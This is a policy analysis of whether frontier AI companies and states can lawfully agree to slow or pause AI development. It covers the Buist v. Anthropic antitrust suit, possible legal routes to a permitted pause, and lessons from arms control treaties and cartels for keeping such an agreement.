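### *Buist v. Anthropic*

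A court may soon have to consider how little can count as an agreement. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*). Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which makes a subscription worth less.

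The plaintiffs want an injunction, treble damages and a jury trial. Small individual losses could add up. If a jury found that 10 million subscribers had each lost $20 (these figures are made up), the total loss would be $200 million and the companies would owe three times that, or $600 million.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. They rely on public statements and press reports, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said days later that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

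Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs say that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent. They do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake, because the engineers' case made that unnecessary.

The alleged acceptance looks weak. Altman's clearest promise was to admit independent evaluators, which does not limit anyone's output, and Musk and Hassabis promised nothing specific. Lehane's remark may matter more, depending on what the companies discussed in those weeks. But an understanding can fall under section 1 even if its terms are too vague for anyone to break, so the companies could be held liable for an agreement that never slowed anyone down.

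No motion to dismiss or ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the suit may complicate steps a company takes alone. Anthropic presented its November delays as its own decision, but the plaintiffs could argue that it was carrying out its part of the agreement.

### When each rival promises to slow down if the other does

Suppose one company announces on Monday that it will halve the compute it uses for training if its main rival does the same. On Tuesday the rival makes the same conditional promise, and on Wednesday both cut back. Their executives have never spoken, and neither company has signed anything.

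The companies would say that each made its own choice after reading the news, as businesses do all the time. *Twombly* protects a company that watches its rival and independently decides to copy it, but here each company has publicly made its decision depend on the other's by saying it will slow down only if the other does. Courts looking for a hidden agreement often ask whether a company did something that would have made no sense for it alone, and both companies have already indicated that slowing down alone would make no sense for them. A court could quite easily find an exchange of promises. The companies would be much safer if the first had cut back unconditionally and the second had followed, but then the first would have had to risk slowing down alone.

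Anthropic made a statement similar to Monday's announcement in June 2026, when it said it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" in a way that others could verify. Without an acceptance, that statement is not an agreement under section 1. But section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair methods of competition, and the FTC has used it against invitations to collude that nobody accepted. In 2006 it charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, with using a call with stock analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled. Anthropic's statement concerned safety and was part of a public policy debate, but like Valassis's invitation, it was conditional on what competitors did.

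OpenAI's charter contains an older example, a promise that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead thinks a promise only to stop competing might count as a decision that OpenAI makes alone. But the other project would have to accept assistance, and under the charter OpenAI would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements". If OpenAI signed one, it might have a contract with a competitor to restrict output.

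An American waiver would not protect AI companies from European law, which could be stricter about announcements like these because it covers "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without ever reaching an agreement. European law does allow some restrictive agreements that bring technical or economic progress and share the benefits with consumers, but companies have to judge for themselves whether theirs qualify. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. The Commission has also punished companies for limiting technical progress, fining Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for colluding to avoid competing on cleaner diesel exhausts.

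### Whether catastrophic risk should change the answer

Some lawyers think a court might be more lenient with AI companies than with engineers. Felstead writes that the dangers of frontier AI are catastrophic and widespread, and that they fall mostly on outsiders. A client who hires a cheap engineer can at least ask whether the bridge is safe, but most people whom an AI catastrophe would harm have no contract with the company that causes it, so competition for customers gives the company little reason to protect them. Felstead thinks this could make a court more favorable to a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test.

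For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a group of antitrust experts and quoted them anonymously. Several thought existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation, and one believed the rule of reason was enough for what companies currently need. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Chamber is a business lobby and its sample was small, so the answers are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

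One contributor objected to any weighing of safety against competition, saying that the engineers' case arguably rules it out and that antitrust agencies have no expertise in it. The contributor added that if judges accepted safety as an excuse, other industries would soon ask them to accept whatever social goal was in fashion. Another warned that industries have a long history of agreeing on anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' requests for an exemption "a ruse".

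Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the subscribers suing the AI companies, says AI could "kill us all" if its safety depends on "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. His clients object to the companies setting the pace of AI development among themselves, but not to their asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

This is a good argument for a common rule, but a weaker one for leaving things as they are. Without a rule or an agreement, each company sets its own pace under pressure from the others, and the public has no more say than before. A judge in an antitrust case, however, can only strike down an agreement or let it stand, and cannot write the regulation that Rowley's clients would accept. Given the engineers' case, a court seems more likely to tell companies to take the matter to Congress than to weigh the risk of catastrophe.

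Antitrust law may keep companies from agreeing to a pause even if there is never a ruling against one. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead argues that the mere perception of antitrust risk can deter a cautious company from cooperating. Its lawyers have to consider years of litigation, treble damages, class actions and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of the federal government's position. Even if the companies solved verification, he writes, Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against signing.

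## Legal routes to a permitted or binding company pause

A frontier company whose lawyers advised against signing a pause agreement could ask the government for protection, such as an antitrust exemption. An exemption would let competitors agree to pause, but it would not make the agreement harder to break. Only a statute, a government order or a contract that a court will enforce can bind them to it.

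An antitrust exemption would make an enforceable pause contract possible. Courts do not enforce illegal agreements, so a company that broke a pause contract today could argue that the contract violated the Sherman Act. With an exemption, it would lose that defence, and the other signatories could sue for damages or ask a judge to order it to stop training. But if all the companies came to regret the pause, they could release one another from the contract, whereas they could not cancel a statute.

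### What the agencies can offer without Congress

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their joint guidelines on collaborations among competitors as outdated. The guidelines had included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, proposes bringing them back with explicit protection for AI safety research and an explanation of when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. By June, the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and Felstead reports that respondents asked them in several submissions to shield safety cooperation between AI companies. The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines by early December 2026.

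A company can also ask the Justice Department or the FTC about its own plan. The Justice Department answers with a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, and the FTC issues advisory opinions. An answer usually takes months, but the agencies can move faster. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they promised to answer urgent health requests within a week of receiving the information they needed.

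However, a favourable letter covers only one agency's present intentions. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, and a judge could find the pause illegal per se. A waiver from federal officials would have the same weakness, because they can promise not to sue but only Congress can take away a subscriber's right to treble damages.

### Joint research and the exclusion for limits on output

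Congress has relaxed antitrust law for companies that do research together. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason. Partners who notify both agencies within 90 days of signing also owe only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit. In the earlier hypothetical example, the companies would owe $200 million instead of $600 million. The act extends these protections to similar claims under state law, and companies don't need anyone's approval to receive them.

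Joint safety testing could qualify, but a pause could not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow limits on output that companies can link to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, through a transparent and time-limited process. If Congress only made such pauses subject to the rule of reason, companies would still face the engineers' case, in which the Supreme Court refused to count public safety as a benefit. Congress would have to specify that safety counts as a benefit, or permit the pauses outright.

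### The Defense Production Act

The strongest antitrust protection in existing law is probably section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. If the president finds a threat to national defence, the government can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that helps meet it. The act's definition of national defence includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could achieve the agreement's purpose. Companies that follow the agreement then have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims under federal law and similar state laws. Unlike most of the act's other powers, section 708 has no expiry date.

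The government used the Defense Production Act's provision for voluntary agreements during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Federal Emergency Management Agency opened talks with manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies in May 2020, and their agreement took effect on August 17. It let competitors share information and plan together, under government supervision, to get protective equipment, drugs and ventilators to where they were most needed.

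That is an awkward precedent for a pause, because the aim in 2020 was to get more supplies to hospitals, and a pause would hold products back. But section 708 is not expressly limited to raising production, and a government that regarded runaway AI as a threat to critical infrastructure could make a reasonable case for using it. The government would not have to wait for Congress, and three months is fast for antitrust law. However, the president would have to want the pause. Companies could also leave, as participants in the pandemic agreement could, so they would still have the same reasons to defect even after section 708 removed the legal obstacle to a pause.

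### A narrow exemption

Congress could instead write an antitrust exemption for AI safety. Felstead's model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. He sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers some research shared between AI companies, but would prefer Congress to mention AI explicitly. A pause would need much broader wording, because rivals would be agreeing to stop training rather than only sharing information about threats.

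Exemptions can also expire. Congress limited the 2015 act to ten years, let it lapse in October 2025, and revived it only temporarily that November. If an exemption lapsed during a three-year pause, the companies would have to choose between resuming work and risking a lawsuit.

An antitrust exemption came closer to passing in 2026 than the public argument in September might suggest. Senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but none appears to have become law by early December.

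| Route | Who approves it | Protection from federal agencies | Protection from state attorneys general and treble damages | Time needed | Binds companies to pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance or a review letter | Justice Department or FTC | Yes in practice, until the agency changes its mind | None | Usually months | No |
| Joint research act, as it stands | Nobody, but companies notify both agencies | None for a pause | None for a pause | Up to 90 days to notify | No |
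| Section 708 agreement | President and attorney general | Yes | Yes | About three months in 2020 | No |
| Narrow exemption | Congress and the president | Yes, within its terms | Yes, if Congress includes state law | Unpredictable | Only if companies also sign a contract |
| Statute ordering a stop | Congress and the president | Yes | Yes | Unpredictable | Yes |

None of these routes binds foreign competition authorities. Companies would face the least risk from those authorities under a statute, because each company could obey it without coordinating with the others.

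### Who wants a waiver and who refuses

Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them slow development together. A waiver for conversations might let companies discuss test results and danger thresholds, but it would not obviously let them promise to stop training.

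The Trump administration's phrase "moat-digging" refers to an established company's efforts to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, had already made the same accusation. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports him saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The regulations would keep newcomers out, and the exemption would let established companies cooperate. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He does not oppose all guidance on collaboration, since he dissented in 2024 when the FTC voted to withdraw the old guidelines.

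*Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reposts a Politico report in which two Republican senators object to such an exemption. Josh Hawley answers "Absolutely not", and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accuses AI executives of trying to lock in a monopoly. Cruz added, "if you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't". A company could follow that advice without an exemption, but it would be slowing down alone.

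President Trump objects to the slowdown itself. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump blamed warnings about AI on unidentified "negative forces", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (PBS News, 2026). He accepted that AI needs some regulation but gave no details. *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he had dinner with Amodei two weeks later and still opposed slowing down, arguing that strict rules could let China overtake the United States. A better-drafted waiver would not answer that objection, which applies equally to a section 708 agreement or a statute.

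David Sacks rejected the regulatory route in August, saying a federal agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", after the American driving licence offices notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while China carried on without the same constraints. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replies that more than 3,000 restaurants compete in San Francisco despite food safety rules, though he concedes that large chains probably find those rules easier to follow.

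Kahn also reports that Amodei answered the charge of protecting incumbents by saying that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. This is a fair answer for rules about testing and disclosure, but during a pause an exempt company could catch up while the leaders waited. Congress would have to set the threshold low enough to cover any company that could reach the frontier during the pause, and a longer pause would mean covering more companies.

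Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption. One preferred guidance because agencies can correct it more easily than Congress can correct a law. Another thought the rule of reason could handle current needs, but wanted "prompt (!) responses" to requests for review letters. A third distrusted a one-size-fits-all law from Congress and thought a review letter would suit the problem well, but had little confidence in today's agencies. At least one expert would accept an exemption for explicit coordination. Another expert rejected any exemption and wanted developers regulated in advance, arguing that they had already proved they do not put safety first.

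Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse and offer a way to structure safety talks without one until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than the argument over a waiver implies. Both points are easier to accept for joint safety work than for a pause, because companies can probably compare test results under current law, but section 708 is the only existing route that would give a pause agreement much protection.

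In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), legislators from New York, Illinois and California urged all frontier companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it, but offered no legal protection. A state can shield private companies from federal antitrust law only if it clearly adopts a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises the companies, and a public appeal does neither. The subscribers sued fifteen days later.

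Since a 1961 case about railroads that campaigned against truckers, the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors from antitrust liability when they jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore lobby together for a statute that forces both to pause, although they might break antitrust law by agreeing to the same pause themselves.

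### Statutes that would set the pace

Felstead considers a statute that orders developers to stop at specified capability thresholds the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. Amodei published an early outline of a weaker kind of law on November 30. It has five elements:

1. requirements to assess risks
2. testing and auditing
3. embedded evaluators
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
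5. pacing of the frontier

The first three would help outsiders see what a company is doing, and only the last two would limit how fast it develops AI. The speed limit is the required wait before a company may use a new model to build the next one. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so his law would slow companies down without halting them.

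The AI Futures Project would go further. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out four options, which they describe as tentative and developed in about a week. They would start with the simplest and move towards better rules that are harder to administer.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for customers. An auditor would then have to check only whether any chips were doing something else. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap until a rule that allows some training is ready.

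The second option divides up each company's compute. For example, at least 70% would go to serving customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check the split. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety compute, so any of that research that advanced capabilities would help every rival too. Auditors therefore would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety. The government would also measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the minimums accordingly.

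In Gan's model of three racing companies, a 5% ceiling would cut capability research by nine-tenths. The 70% minimum would have most of the effect, since a safety requirement alone did not stop the companies from racing with the rest of their compute.

The third option, an alternative to the second, is closest to Amodei's speed limit. Companies would have to wait some months, perhaps nine, after training a model before using it for AI research. That is much longer than the 60 to 90 days that Parekh attributes to Amodei's proposal, or Anthropic's own 14 days. Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, which could be difficult when the same model also writes the company's ordinary software.

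Lifland and colleagues would ideally regulate the danger directly. Under their last option, independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk per month. Companies would have a commercial reason to look for safer ways to build AI, because finding one would let them go faster. But a company that ran a 1% risk every month would still have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If five companies did so and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 45%. Nobody can yet measure such risks accurately, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that because the estimates are subjective, a malicious or incompetent government could misuse this rule more easily than the others.

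They believe the US government could require companies to pace themselves today with almost no further preparation. The machinery for this may be ready, at least for the first option, but Congress would still have to pass a law. The chances of that improve somewhat in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders support a bill but that the White House may not welcome it. If Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans.

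A statute would also need penalties large enough to deter violations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, limits fines to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, so the company would take in the maximum fine in about eight minutes. A pause law with fines that small would be legally binding but would hardly deter a company that wanted to cheat. A court order to shut down a training run would be far more effective, because executives who defied it could go to jail for contempt.

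## Keeping an agreement that no court will enforce

An American judge can jail executives who ignore an order to stop a training run, but nobody has that power over the governments of the United States and China. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to make them keep their word. The term doesn't imply chaos, since governments keep most of their treaties most of the time.

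International courts depend on states agreeing to appear and then choosing to obey. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by backing rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a United Nations Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China rejected a 2016 arbitration ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. Only the Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, and the United States and China each have a veto there, so either could block sanctions against itself for breaking a pause.

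A pause between them would have to be a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party prefers to keep although no court can compel it.

### What states use instead

The main substitute for a court is reciprocity, in which each side keeps its promise only while the other does. Take the original prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum started from, and suppose the two states play it every year. Each gets 3 a year if both hold back and 2 if both race, and a state that cheats gets 4 in the year it does so. If the other state then races for good, cheating pays only if

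one-time gain > yearly loss afterwards × expected number of later years.

Suppose a state gains 1 by breaking the agreement, then loses 1 in each later year of the rivalry because its rival punishes it. If the rivalry has a 90% chance of continuing after each year, the state can expect nine more years of it, so it would lose 9 to gain 1. At 50%, it can expect only one more year and breaks even. Advanced AI could undermine reciprocity because a rival could not punish a state that had won a decisive lead by cheating.

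Reputation gives states another reason to comply, since a government that breaks one treaty may find others unwilling to sign the next. This seems a fairly weak restraint on great powers. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, and other governments kept making agreements with Washington. Sanctions hurt more, but a large state can retaliate, as China did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earth metals in response to American tariffs.

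Arms control treaties usually let a party withdraw after three or six months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its "supreme interests" at risk. This option makes governments more willing to sign. The notice period also makes an open exit much less dangerous than a secret one, because the rival has time to prepare while the withdrawing state waits.

A pause agreement that no court will enforce ultimately relies on each side's threat to start racing again or, in the extreme, to sabotage or bomb the other side's data centres. Gan used a model of two states to show that such a threat deters nobody if carrying it out would be worse for the side making it than letting the cheat get ahead.

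### Why a lasting agreement is harder to reach

Reciprocity works best when both sides expect a long future together, but that expectation can also make an agreement harder to reach. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). States have to settle the terms before they can enforce them, and the longer they expect an agreement to last, the more it is worth holding out for better terms.

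Suppose a deal would give 60 a year to the side that gets its preferred terms and 40 to the other (the figures are made up). A state offered 40 could refuse for a year, losing 40, in the hope that its rival gives way. If the deal will last only one year, the better terms are worth an extra 20, so the state should sign. If the deal will last ten years, they are worth an extra 200, and holding out makes sense if the rival has more than a 20% chance of giving way. Both sides can reason this way, in which case neither signs. Better inspection can make the problem worse, because it makes the deal more likely to last.

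A long AI pause would make this problem acute, because whoever was ahead at the start would stay ahead. The United States would want to stop while it leads, and China would want to catch up first or receive something in return. Companies would also disagree over terms. A cap on training compute would hurt the company with the most chips, while a waiting period before using new models in research would hurt the company with the best new model.

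Long negotiations could make an AI agreement harder to keep. In *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Two years of hard bargaining could therefore leave both sides with hidden compute and less reason to trust the agreement they sign.

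Fearon noted that governments rarely negotiate deals they think they could not enforce. Existing treaties are therefore mostly ones that governments thought they could enforce, so their record probably makes enforcement look easier than it would be for an AI pause.

### Treaties that members can leave

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett examined how many countries a self-enforcing treaty can hold. He counted a treaty as stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. In the simplest models, a stable treaty often has only two or three members when cooperation would achieve the most. If a country leaves, the remaining members can punish it only by relaxing their own efforts, which hurts them too, and a large group would rather carry on without it.

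Two members may be enough to start an AI pause, as Dean Ball suggested, but a small treaty leaves outsiders free to catch up. Barrett's later book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) explains how the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, avoided this problem. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, so staying outside became expensive, and eventually every country joined. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no comparable penalty. If a treaty punishes violations more heavily than withdrawal, it encourages members who violate it to leave. Canada was on course to miss its Kyoto target by a wide margin and announced in 2011 that it was leaving, which it could do without legal penalty.

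The Montreal Protocol put pressure on countries to join by restricting members' trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members. An AI treaty could restrict access to advanced chips in the same way, because a handful of factories make nearly all of them. This would put less pressure on China than on most other countries, because China is building its own chip industry.

Fear of a shared catastrophe could help too, but only under certain conditions. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of players contribute money to prevent a shared loss. When players knew how much the group needed, most groups raised it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When players did not know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, because nobody could tell whether their own contribution would matter. Governments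 considering an AI pause are in a similar position, since nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control. A laboratory game with small sums is weak evidence about how superpowers would behave, but it suggests that agreeing on where the danger begins may help a pause more than agreeing on how bad it would be.

### A company pact without an exemption

Courts could make a pause agreement easier to keep between companies than between states, but only if the companies had an antitrust exemption. Without one, a court would refuse to enforce the agreement and might penalize the companies for making it.

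The companies would also have fewer ways than states to catch or punish a defector. A government can spy on a rival or impose sanctions on it. If several AI companies jointly boycotted another for breaking the pause, the boycott could be a second antitrust violation. Their position would be much like that of a cartel, whose members must police a deal that the law forbids.

Cartels nevertheless last about five years on average, according to *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a review of the evidence by the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow. Many collapse within a year, while others last for decades. Cheating destroyed some, but new competitors and the need to renegotiate when market conditions changed were bigger problems.

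In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow studied recent international cartels and separated those that antitrust authorities ended from those that collapsed on their own. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, which may be partly because cartels in trouble have more cheats to retaliate against. Cartels that had planned how to compensate members when sales shifted were more likely to survive. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that sold more than its share had to buy from members that had sold less. An AI pact could similarly require a company that exceeded its training limit to share what it had learned, which would remove its advantage without ending the pact.

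A pause would probably last less than the five years one might estimate from cartels. Economists know mostly about the cartels that authorities caught. A cartel also raises its members' profits from the start, whereas a pause makes them wait for revenue. Cartel members can match a rival's price cut within days, but AI companies might need months to match a rival's new model. Both main causes of cartel failure would also threaten a pause, because new companies keep entering AI and each new discovery could make the agreed limits obsolete. Members of a pause would have one advantage, since they could announce their agreement and hire auditors openly, while a cartel has to hide.

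The contrast between governed companies and ungoverned states therefore depends on what the government does. If it passes a pause law, companies are subject to a court's authority in a way that states are not. If it passes no such law and leaves antitrust law in place, two states have more ways to enforce a treaty than companies have to enforce their pact.

### Three arms control treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A state could take a complaint to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Soviet Union had helped to draft the convention and then secretly built a huge weapons programme behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials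 blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

The Biological Weapons Convention survived the Soviet Union's violation partly because the United States had little to gain from matching it. President Nixon had already given up offensive biological weapons in 1969, and nuclear weapons deterred a Soviet attack. Neither condition would hold for a state that discovered a rival's secret AI programme during a pause.

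The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles, on the reasoning that each side would otherwise build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. American satellites could detect large violations, and in 1983 they spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, but admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty and then dismantled it.

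The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended because the United States withdrew under its terms, not because either side cheated. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice because he wanted missile defences against smaller powers such as North Korea. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake and renounced another arms treaty that had never taken effect, but it did little else at the time. Deterrence had kept the United States in the treaty for 30 years, and there was no other constraint to keep it in once Washington worried less about Russia's reaction.

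The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, signed in 1987, had much stronger inspections. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspectors kept visiting until 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied. The main American response, withdrawal from the treaty, came five years later, in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

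That delay was tolerable because a few dozen extra missiles did not decide who would win a war. An AI pause might not survive a delay of five months. Inspectors can also watch workers destroy missiles and radars. As Barnett points out, a state that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove that no copy remained, since the weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Ending a violation might therefore not restore the earlier balance.

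### Making other countries comply

In November 2025, Peter Barnett and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty with much stronger enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of AI far more capable than people, potentially for decades.

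The coalition would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. The ban would be strict even by 2025 standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit. States would also restrict research into better training methods, and nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

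Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps two years before someone else did. Their treaty therefore aims to include every country. Its members would first offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that still refused to join could face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, economic sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members would disrupt those countries' AI projects.

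This solves much of Barrett's problem, because it penalises countries for staying outside. It would probably work on a country that imports all its chips, but it would be riskier against Russia or another nuclear power, which could retaliate if the coalition attacked its data centres. The United States and China would supervise the other members through an executive council, but nobody would supervise the two of them. The draft supports each country's independent checks on the other, so their compliance would still depend on reciprocity and threats.

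Fearon's problem also remains. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not exist. They argue that governments should still accept the treaty's drawbacks, because even a 10% chance of human extinction is a far greater risk than governments tolerate from nuclear power or other dangerous industries.

The limits would also need frequent revision. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If that continued, a model that needed 10²⁴ operations when the treaty began would need only 10²² after about four years at the slow rate, or 14 months at the fast one. It would then escape monitoring. This is why the treaty restricts research as well as chips, although research is much easier to hide.

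Another approach is to build the rules into the chips. In *Part III* of their study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a security processor to each AI chip that could prove what the chip has been doing or block forbidden work. If two blocs distrusted each other, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two gave different answers. This comes closer to replacing a court than any treaty clause does, because the hardware could stop a violation before anyone had to detect or punish it.

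States would still have to check that nobody had tampered with the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in every 1,000. If a state slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, testers would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, assuming that the tests recognize every compromised device they examine. With 10,000, Barnett's low estimate of what a frontier training run may need, the chance would exceed 99.99%. But a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a finished model, and testing would not address ordinary chips that a state has already stockpiled. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to search for those chips, and rely on retaliation to deter states from using them.

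### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to much less than any of these proposals. Their written commitments date from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces the official Chinese list, in which AI is the seventh point. The two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November, and open a communication channel for AI incidents.

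The White House published nearly the same terms, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The White House added that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. A channel like this could prevent an accident from looking like an attack, and a government could use it to raise suspicions during a pause. But it sets no limits on AI development, so neither state would break the agreement by building AI faster.

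American officials seem to want to keep any AI agreement with China free of outside enforcement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a speech before the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow down.

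The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and what is known about their discussion of AI comes mostly from later remarks. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but he did not define it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the next day that both leaders want humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he also referred only to "major military actions", a much narrower promise. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

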